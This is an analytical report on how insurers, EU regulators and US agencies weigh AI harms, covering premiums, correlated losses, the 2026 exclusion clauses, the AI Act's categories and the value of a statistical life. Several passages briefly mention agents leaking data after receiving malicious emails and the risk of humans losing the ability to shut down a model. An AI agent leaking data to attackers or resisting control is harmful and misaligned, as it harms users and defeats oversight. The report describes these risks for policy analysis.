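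Because the age weights were published, critics could easily quote and attack the formula, and researchers could easily remove it and recalculate the burden of every disease. Oregon's use of the QALY attracted much less scrutiny after 1993 and was still going on when a federal agency asked about it in 2022. The attacks also give officials a reason to leave their weights unstated, since a vague judgment that a treatment is "not a priority" is much harder to challenge in court than a published score.

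The disability weights have been harder to reform than the age weights. Researchers can set every age weight to 1 and still have a working measure of disease, but if they set every disability weight to 0, the measure counts blindness, chronic pain and depression only when they kill someone.

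## How insurers price and exclude AI harms

An insurer estimates how much each harm will cost in claims and sets premiums to cover the total, so a harm counts for as much as the law and the policy oblige the insurer to pay. Unlike health economists, who choose and publish the QALY's weights, the insurer can rank harms without choosing any weights. Companies that use AI can lower their premiums by preventing harms, and they save most by preventing those that cost insurers most.

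### What a premium counts

A premium is the total expected loss across everything the policy covers, plus a loading. The loading is a mark-up for the insurer's running costs, its profit and the capital it holds in case claims are worse than expected.

Take an invented policy for a company that uses AI to answer customers and screen job applicants. The loading is 40%.

| Loss | Yearly probability | Cost | Expected loss | With loading |
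|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | $56,000 |
| Bodily injury | 0.01% | $10 million | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Discrimination claim | 1% | $300,000 | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Total | | | $44,000 | $61,600 |

If the insurer adjusts its price to the risk, halving the chance of a leak saves the company $28,000 a year. Ending all discrimination claims saves $4,200, and preventing all injuries saves $1,400. The company therefore has more financial reason to prevent leaks, without anyone at the insurer having to decide that leaks matter more than discrimination. A manager who has $20,000 a year for safety and looks only at the premium will spend it on leaks, even if the same money would stop every discrimination claim.

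A harm has weight in this calculation only if someone can claim for it. Suppose the hiring screen wrongly rejects 500 people a year because of their age. Most of them never learn why, so the chance that one of them sues and wins is 1% a year. The expected loss of $3,000 is then $6 per wrongful rejection. If the AI also produced false stories that misled voters, the premium would probably not change, because an individual voter can rarely sue over a damaged election.

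The terms of the policy remove more. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the insured part of a loss S as

min(max(S − D, 0), C)

where D is the deductible, the part the policyholder pays first, and C is the limit, the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $5 million, the discrimination claim counts as $250,000 and the injury as $5 million, half its real cost. The rest falls on the policyholder, or on the victim if the policyholder can't pay.

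Insurers may also charge extra for the possibility of a very bad year. The formula that Xu and colleagues use adds a multiple of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. This doesn't change the ranking in the invented policy, because losses occur in only about 3% of years, so the worst 5% includes all of them. If the insurer uses the worst 0.1% of years instead, the average loss is $2.8 million. Bodily injury accounts for more than a third of that, compared with about 2% of the ordinary expected loss, and discrimination claims account for none of it. The choice of cutoff therefore affects how much weight each type of harm gets.

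### How income enters the price

Damages for a disabling injury usually include the victim's lost earnings, so the same injury costs an insurer more when the victim has a higher income. Suppose two people are injured and can no longer work. Each would have worked for another 25 years, one earning $30,000 a year and the other $150,000. Their lost earnings are $750,000 and $3.75 million before discounting. With $500,000 of medical care each, the claims come to $1.25 million and $4.25 million.

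With a yearly probability of 0.01% and a loading of 40%, the hazard adds $175 to the premium if it threatens the lower earner and $595 if it threatens the higher earner. A $400-a-year safeguard that removes the hazard therefore saves money only when the higher earner is at risk. People who are retired or look after relatives without pay have no wages to lose, so injuring them can cost less still. Damages for pain only partly close the gap.

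Awards for discrimination also depend on income when they include lost pay, since a person wrongly rejected for a low-wage job has lost less pay. Injured employees in the United States mostly claim workers' compensation, which usually replaces a share of their wages, instead of suing their employer.

Tying damages to victims' incomes is defensible as a rule for compensation, because it aims to put victims back in the financial position they would have had, but it is much harder to defend as a rule for deciding whom to protect first. The DALY excludes income by design, and government agencies generally apply one value of a statistical life to rich and poor alike, but premiums based on damages still reflect differences in income.

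### What makes a risk insurable

Some hazards never get a price because insurers will not cover them. The industry usually judges whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

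| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Failures may be systematic |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| The average loss is predictable | Losses vary widely and there is little history |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Data are scarce, though this should improve |
| Insurer and customer have similar information | Insurers struggle to check how customers use AI |
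| Customers can afford an adequate premium | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits are high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
| Cover is legally permissible | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective, but the most serious problems they find are all among the first five, which concern whether an actuary can calculate a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, finds three outright failures in the same assessment, including the largest possible loss and the gap in information. It illustrates the spread of losses with examples from 812 Canadian dollars, for false advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's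 $1.5 billion settlement with copyright holders. CSIS attributes the whole range to AI generating false content, but the Anthropic settlement concerned copyright, so an insurer that priced the two hazards separately would face less uncertainty than the range implies.

The information gap creates two problems. A company may take less care once it is insured because someone else will pay (moral hazard), and the companies with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection). Jia and colleagues found signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. Demand for AI cover was higher among businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise demand, which suggests that buyers mainly want protection from large losses to their own firms. The survey did not include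 the people whom those firms' AI systems might harm.

### When one failure causes thousands of claims

Insurance works by pooling risks that are largely independent. If an insurer sells the invented policy to 10,000 companies whose losses are independent, claims in a typical year come to about $440 million, give or take $30 million, and the $616 million in premiums comfortably covers them.

Now suppose that all 10,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the model costs every company $1 million. The expected loss per policy rises by only about $10,000, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion.

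Selling more policies would not help. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy does not shrink to zero but approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here q is the probability of the shared failure, S is the average loss per policy when it happens, and I is the average loss in an ordinary year. With the figures above, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about $95,000 per policy, more than the premium, no matter how many companies join.

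*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so the assumption of a shared model is plausible. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the failure of such a provider against a condensed version of Berliner's criteria for insurability. The timing is random enough, and customers cannot cause the failure through carelessness. But the losses are not independent, the total has no clear upper bound, and a premium high enough to cover it would exceed what customers are willing to pay. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but a storm has a measurable strength and an agreed start, and investors take on storm risk through catastrophe bonds. Leung and colleagues argue that investors have not yet done the same with AI risk because nobody has agreed on an event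 that would trigger payment.

No product in the sample covers losses that accumulate across an insurer's customers. In the invented ranking at the start of this report, the insurer gave mass-scale harm a weight of zero. The market comes close to that for failures of a shared model because insurers cannot pool the risk, however bad they think the harm would be.

Model developers also use their contracts to shift risk to the businesses that build on their models. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. The big developers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but usually not against claims for wrongful death, bodily injury or employment discrimination.

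### A map of what insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues tried to find out which AI threats insurers accept. They listed 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security researchers maintain, and 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items are products or add-ons that expressly cover AI, six are older kinds of policy that may or may not cover it, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations of threat and item from public documents, and settled disagreements by discussion. They used AI models to help find sources.

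| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues sort the results into four tiers. The insured tier has seven threats, including copyright infringement, bias and hallucination, which is false output that a model presents as fact. The silent tier includes employees using AI tools without permission. For the excluded tier, they stress that refusing to cover a threat is a business choice, since other insurers often cover it. The last tier holds three threats outside ordinary insurance. One is the failure of a model that many companies use. Another is "AI-washing", in which a company misleads investors about its use of AI. Insurers have never covered deliberate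 deception. The third is an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can send messages out, which together let attackers steal the data. Leung and colleagues want companies to redesign such agents before seeking cover.

The study's main weakness is that it measures insurers' public statements, not which claims they pay. If a product page named "hallucination", the coders counted hallucination as covered, regardless of the contract's terms. Leung and colleagues therefore treat 52.7% as an upper bound.

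The counts also contain weights. Every combination counts equally, so a specialist product with a few customers matters as much as an exclusion that any American insurer can attach to its standard policy. The list of threats is also slanted, and a labour inspector's list would have produced different percentages. Ten of the 55 rows concern add-on "skills" for AI agents, one concerns bias, and none concerns injuries caused by software that sets the pace of work.

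Insurance coverage also does not closely match the record of harm. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026, Leung and colleagues found that seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although there were no recorded incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported because a slow decline in accuracy rarely attracts news coverage. Even so, insurers seem to have started with failures they can measure and define in a contract.

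### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most American businesses had some AI cover by accident, because their commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures other people or damages their property, did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional clauses that change this. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives descriptions of the clauses from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

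| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes wrongs such as libel and some invasions of privacy. The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. Lawyers could dispute whether a hiring tool's score counts as a response.

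Harm only has to "arise out of" generative AI to be excluded, however little of the work the AI did. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may refuse to pay. CSIS quotes a broader clause from the insurer W. R. Berkley, which bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved.

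Insurers were quick to file exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* lists Liberty Mutual, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway among the insurers that filed most. CSIS, citing the news site The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

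A filing only permits an insurer to use a clause. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same 2,369 filing records, which do not show how many customers' policies contain the clause. AIG obtained the option and then said it had no current plans to use it. But a lawyer Jergler interviewed expects the filings to lead to wide use soon.

Insurers' concern about AI is based on how quickly losses could multiply, not on a wave of payouts. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes an entire faulty run, so that one error leads to thousands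 of identical claims.

The clauses exclude some of the AI harms that conventional insurance still covered. CSIS describes a chart, adapted from the broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight common types of corporate insurance. Coverage was available for only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for nine more. Bodily injury and property damage from faulty AI were among the harms with available coverage, under general and product liability policies. CG 40 47 now lets insurers exclude these two harms. Data leaks and discrimination claims mostly fall under cyber and employment insurance, where insurers still price them. An insurer that uses the form therefore gives AI-related physical injury a weight of zero in the liability premium and leaves the weights of data leaks and discrimination unchanged.

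Whether losing injury cover makes a company more careful depends on its wealth. The hypothetical company's premium would fall by $1,400, but it would have to pay for a $10 million injury itself. A company that could afford this would have more reason to prevent injuries than it did with cover. A company with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, so it has little more reason to prevent a $10 million injury than a $1 million one, and a person with a $10 million injury would go mostly uncompensated.

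### Pricing by test scores and safeguards

Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Actuaries normally estimate next year's claims from past ones. But by the group's figures, the length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past claims come from systems that companies no longer use. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data", adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, and require red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

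For example, a tester might send 1,000 malicious emails to each of two agents and find that the first leaks data eight times and the second four times. If an insurer assumed that real leaks would follow the same ratio, it would charge the second agent's owner $28,000 less for the hypothetical policy. The insurer could offer this discount before anyone had suffered a leak, which is an advantage over waiting for claims.

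The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this kind of insurance. Leung and colleagues list its cover at $50 million and note that it is tied to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC would gain if other insurers and regulators accepted such audits as evidence of safety. The report has more than thirty other contributors, including employees of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout is responsible for all its claims.

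Under this system, whoever designs the tests sets many of the weights. If the tests measure leaks and not discrimination, a company gets no discount for a fairer hiring tool. Other proposals have similar gaps. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) proposes basing prices largely on how much authority an AI system has to act by itself. A hiring model that only recommends candidates would rate as low risk on that scale, though its recommendations could shut out thousands of people. Xu and colleagues score each action an agent takes and multiply the score by how irreversible the action is, so in their model an action that only reads data, such as opening a stranger's medical file, can never produce a loss.

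How well such scores predict losses is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents. It ranked a run that went wrong above one that did not about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model that would be hard to explain to customers reached 68%. An insurer could use a signal that weak across thousands of policies, but would misprice many individual ones.

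### Can insurers regulate AI?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that insurers can reduce harm as well as pay for it. Insurance weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers strengthen that incentive when they inspect customers, set conditions and charge more for bad practice. Harm falls overall only if the second effect is larger than the first.

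Trout argues that this is most likely when the company had too little incentive to begin with. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its $5 million, so its expected loss is $5,000. A safeguard that costs $20,000 and halves the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $2,500, so the firm won't buy it. If the law made the firm insure the full $100 million, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would cut the premium by at least $50,000 and the firm would buy it.

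Insurance pricing rewards a safeguard only if the insurer notices it. If the insurer can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, it charges both the same price, which gives neither a reason to improve. Experience with cyber insurance counts against the idea that pricing will make firms safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's 2025 paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which Trout cites, treats that experience as a warning that such policies may do little for AI safety. Trout acknowledges past failures of regulation by insurance. Some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, and some encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

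CSIS credits insurers' requirements with determining what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. It also reports that the cyber insurance market matured over about twenty years without ever building the means to verify what customers did. These claims can both be true because an insurer can get thousands of companies to fill in the same questionnaire without finding out whether the answers are accurate.

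Trout replies that insurers should regulate only some risks. Customers and competitors already punish companies for small accidents and faulty products, so insurers can add little there. They have the most potential to help with catastrophes that harm outsiders. For the leading AI developers, Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, through a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own jointly. The law would forbid a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored. With only a few customers and one kind of risk, the insurer could inspect developers closely, and it would have no rivals to undercut it.

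This answers the objection about competition well, but it doesn't solve the problem of pricing, because the catastrophes Trout wants insurers to regulate have the least data and the largest correlated losses. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear without legislation. Until one does, limits on catastrophic risk come mainly from statutory duties and the thresholds in developers' own policies.

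CSIS points out that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses, but it answers that legislation on new technology often fails or arrives too late. That may justify letting insurers act first, but it doesn't give people harmed by AI systems any say over what insurers count.

The best evidence that insurers can improve safety comes from other industries. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice cases. Doctors used the lessons to improve their practice, and deaths fell sharply. In both cases insurers or researchers studied how accidents happened and shared ways to prevent them, so safety improved more because of shared knowledge than because of how individual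 policies were priced.

Insurers have begun to make demands about how customers manage AI. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers structured questions about their AI governance, according to CSIS, and Leung and colleagues report that insurers covering employment claims now want to see documented controls on bias. The demand for bias controls could do more against discrimination than the $4,200 in the invented premium, because a company that fails to meet it may lose its cover. But outsiders can't easily test whether such demands reduce harm, because none of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published record of how its claims developed.

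Xu and colleagues simulated losses instead of using insurance claims data. They took 1,000 real runs of coding agents, assigned a cost to each harmful action by fixed rules, and compared different policies. Accurate premiums made customers pay for the risks they created but did not prevent any losses. When the same information triggered a human review or a restricted test environment before a risky action, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. The exact figure means little because the costs are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that insurers who want fewer accidents have to intervene in how customers use AI as well as charge them for the risk.

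Exclusions may change behaviour mainly by discouraging companies from using AI at all, as CSIS expects. Trout and colleagues recall that construction froze when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Less use would mean fewer AI accidents, but companies would also give up uses that make people safer. Rosanes's article on CG 40 47 discusses employers who use AI to investigate workplace accidents and plan how to prevent the next one. If the AI's output contributes to an injury, the exclusion may leave the employer without cover, a risk the employer could avoid by not using the tool.

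## How regulators rank AI harms

Regulators can give weight to harms that no insurer expects to pay for, such as a distorted election. They do this in two main ways. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, sorts uses and models into categories and attaches duties to each. US federal agencies estimate a proposed rule's effects in dollars where they can and compare the total with the rule's cost.

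### Categories in the AI Act

The AI Act uses the standard definition of risk, but companies find out which rules apply by looking for their system on a list rather than by calculating its risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, shows how the lists work.

The first list covers prohibited practices, including some kinds of social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or students. Some of the bans also set a threshold. Manipulative AI, for example, is illegal only if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm."

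Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements, including ones for risk management and data quality. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers hiring software.

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. It places extra duties on the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which is a measure of computation, not harm. Most other AI systems have only transparency duties or none.

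### How a use becomes high-risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to Annex III if the use meets two conditions. It must fall within one of the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must also be "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from systems already listed.

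The first condition excludes some harms no matter how severe they are. A companion chatbot that encourages its users to hurt themselves does not obviously fit any of the eight areas, so the Commission probably could not add it, even after many deaths. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to change the law.

For the second condition, Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria. Four describe the system: its purpose, how widely it is used, what data it processes, and how far it acts without a human who can overrule it. Two cover harm that has already happened, including documented allegations, and harm that could happen, including how many people it would affect and whether it would fall mostly on one group. Another two are whether the people at risk can opt out and whether they have much less power than whoever uses the system. The last three are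 whether the outcome can be reversed, how large the benefits are, and whether other EU law already deals with the problem.

Several of these criteria favour people whose injuries cost insurers little. An unemployed applicant with no savings may never bring a claim, but under Article 7 her weak position raises the system's assessed risk. The Commission must also ignore claims for damages when it considers what redress existing law offers, so a harm does not count for less because victims can sue. It cannot treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, even if an employer could invite a rejected applicant back.

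By contrast, the test does not list financial loss as a separate harm. An AI agent that loses its users' savings would count only if the Commission treated the loss as an interference with a fundamental right, such as the right to property.

The Act assigns no weights to its eleven criteria. Suppose the Commission wants to add a tool that occasionally injures people, and the closest system already on the list discriminates. To decide whether the first risk is at least equal to the second, officials have to judge how serious injury is relative to discrimination, and the Act provides no standard for that comparison.

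Providers also make some of these judgments. They can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task, but they must document their assessment and register the system. Software that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify for this exemption. Listed systems that profile people, such as software that profiles job applicants, are always high-risk.

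### What counts as a serious incident

The Act also specifies which harms must be reported after they happen. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers four kinds of harm, each with a different threshold.

| Kind of harm | What makes it a serious incident |
|---|---|
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
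| Fundamental rights | A breach of EU obligations intended to protect them |
| Property or the environment | Serious harm |

Rights violations have the lowest threshold because there is no minimum size. One applicant's unlawful rejection could qualify, as could a small leak of personal data, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. A day-long citywide power cut seems to fail the infrastructure test because engineers can restore the supply, but a resulting death would count. Purely financial losses are hard to fit into these categories, as is a loss of trust in elections that involves no breach of the law.

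Reporting deadlines create another ranking. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help them comply with the AI Act. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. The deadlines probably reflect how quickly authorities need to contain each kind of incident rather than how severe it is, since few people would rank a power failure above a death. Still, an official who works through reports in order of deadline will deal with infrastructure disruptions first.

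### The four systemic risks

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include almost any large harm. It covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns these into five types of risk and gives examples that range from major accidents to discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to animals. It then names four risks:

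- helping someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or causing an accident of this kind
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must always assess these four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also look for other risks, but they decide which ones their models pose. Discrimination therefore gets a full assessment only if a developer concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of it. The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the named risks, but the drafters later removed it.

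One legal argument for the shorter list is that a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older, weaker software also discriminates. This is a reason to deal with discrimination elsewhere in the Act, in the rules for high-risk uses, but it doesn't show that discrimination is less severe than a cyberattack.

The Code's description of systemic risks also favours sudden catastrophes. Its "contributing characteristics" include speed, chain reactions and the potential for a few people to cause disproportionate damage. A biased model that slightly lowers the chances of millions of applicants has none of these, though it does have two others on the list, wide reach and hard-to-reverse effects.

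### Which duties came first

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most of them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The four invented hazards from the start of this report would now fall under the Act as follows.

| Hazard | Category | Start of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak by a customer-service agent | Transparency duties only | 2 August 2026 |
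| Biased hiring screen | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that sets warehouse work pace | Probably high-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Misuse of a model in a mass-casualty attack | Systemic risk | 2 August 2026 |

Safety components in regulated products have until 2 August 2028 to comply, but developers of general-purpose models got no such delay. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI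 Act Newsletter #115*).

In practice, the EU is enforcing its rules on catastrophic misuse at least 16 months before its rules on biased hiring tools. Legislators said they delayed the hiring rules because the technical standards companies need and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. They did not argue that discrimination matters less. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but an applicant screened by a biased tool in 2027 will not have the Act's protection.

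Some systems may stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts an AI system for screening job applicants on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling it. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users have to comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents the changes to the law as a simplification that keeps its main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU mostly bought time. That is fair from the point of view of a company that will eventually face the same requirements, but the delay is a substantial change for the people whom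 such systems assess before then.

### Do categories avoid weighing harms?

Whoever drew the boundaries between risk categories had to compare different kinds of harm, such as wrongful rejections and deaths, and the results are still visible in places in the text. But the categories don't require anyone at the Commission to state how many wrongful rejections equal a death, as a weighted sum would.

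For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent attacks or locate suspects. The exception for suspects applies only to certain offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Catching a suspect can therefore outweigh the privacy of everyone who walks past the camera only if the offence is serious enough. Because national sentences differ, the same crime could qualify in one country but not in a neighbouring one. Even when an offence qualifies, police have to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm if they don't use the system, as well as the consequences for people's rights if they do.

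The ban on inferring emotions at work makes a simpler trade-off, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. An employer may not monitor drivers' faces to see whether they are cheerful, but may monitor them to prevent accidents.

Legislators also bargained over the boundaries. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected a deal on the amendments in late April, but disagreements about the list of regulated products delayed it. In the final text they moved machinery to a part of the list where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery by August 2028. The text calls these "health and safety requirements", so it is not yet clear how well they will protect workers against harms such as a factory machine recording what they do. Legislators also narrowed the definition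 of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves convenience or efficiency.

The same negotiations added two bans, on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. In the law's preamble, the European Union acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but argues that they are proportionate, partly because the ban on intimate images covers only realistic ones. Cartoons remain legal, so the Act puts the victims' dignity above the producer's freedom only when the picture looks real.

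One advantage of fixing weights in this way is that a company can't offset a banned practice by being very safe in other respects, as it could in a weighted sum. Another is that elected legislators set the boundaries in public, whereas few people see an insurer's pricing model. Penalties also rank violations roughly by severity, since the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

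However, the Act does not rank systems within the high-risk category. An exam-grading tool and a system that assesses asylum claims have to meet broadly the same requirements. The Act requires the provider to make sure that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk" are acceptable. Judging the overall risk means combining injuries with violations of rights, so the company that sells the system has to make the comparison that the categories seemed to avoid.

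### The price of a statistical life

US agencies make the comparison openly, at least for deaths. Their main tool is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the dollar amount an agency counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. It isn't a price for any particular person's life. Economists derive it from how much money people accept to take on small increases in their own risk, or pay for small reductions.

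Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,370 more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job together receive $13.7 million more and can expect one additional death. The VSL is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

VSL = $1,370 / 0.0001 = $13.7 million

Jobs differ in more than risk, so researchers use statistics to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, experience, industry and other factors. If one additional death per 10,000 workers is associated with 2.74% higher pay, and the average worker earns $50,000, the extra pay is again $1,370.

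The US Department of Transportation based its figure on nine such studies, which averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It adjusts the figure for inflation and real earnings growth, which brought it to $13.7 million for 2024. Other agencies use their own figures. The department also values injuries as fractions of a death, derived from estimates of lost QALYs. A minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one as 0.593. Because these fractions are published, anyone can work out that 333 minor injuries count about the same as one death and that preventing a serious injury is worth about $1.4 million.

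The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted a rule in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking in new cars. The agency estimated that each year the rule would cost $354 million and prevent at least 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries. At $13.7 million per life saved, preventing the deaths alone is worth $4.9 billion a year, about 14 times the cost.

Wages are a questionable basis for the value agencies place on preventing a death. The method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones. A worker who doesn't know the risk, or has no other offer, may accept little extra pay, which lowers the estimate for everyone. The data also leave out children and retired people. But unlike insurers, agencies at least don't lower the figure when the people at risk earn less.

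### Harms without a price

Discrimination is harder to value in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a rule requiring audits of hiring software costs $200 million a year and prevents 20,000 wrongful rejections. The applicants gain pay, but without the rule, employers would usually have hired other people, who would have received that pay instead. Economists call this a transfer and leave it out of the total. The benefits they count are mainly shorter job searches and more suitable hires. The applicants' humiliation and unequal treatment, which are the main reasons for banning discrimination, have no market price.

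An agency can describe effects it hasn't quantified in words next to the dollar total. A 2011 presidential order expressly allows agencies to consider values that are hard or impossible to quantify, including fairness and human dignity. But readers tend to remember the total, which excludes these effects.

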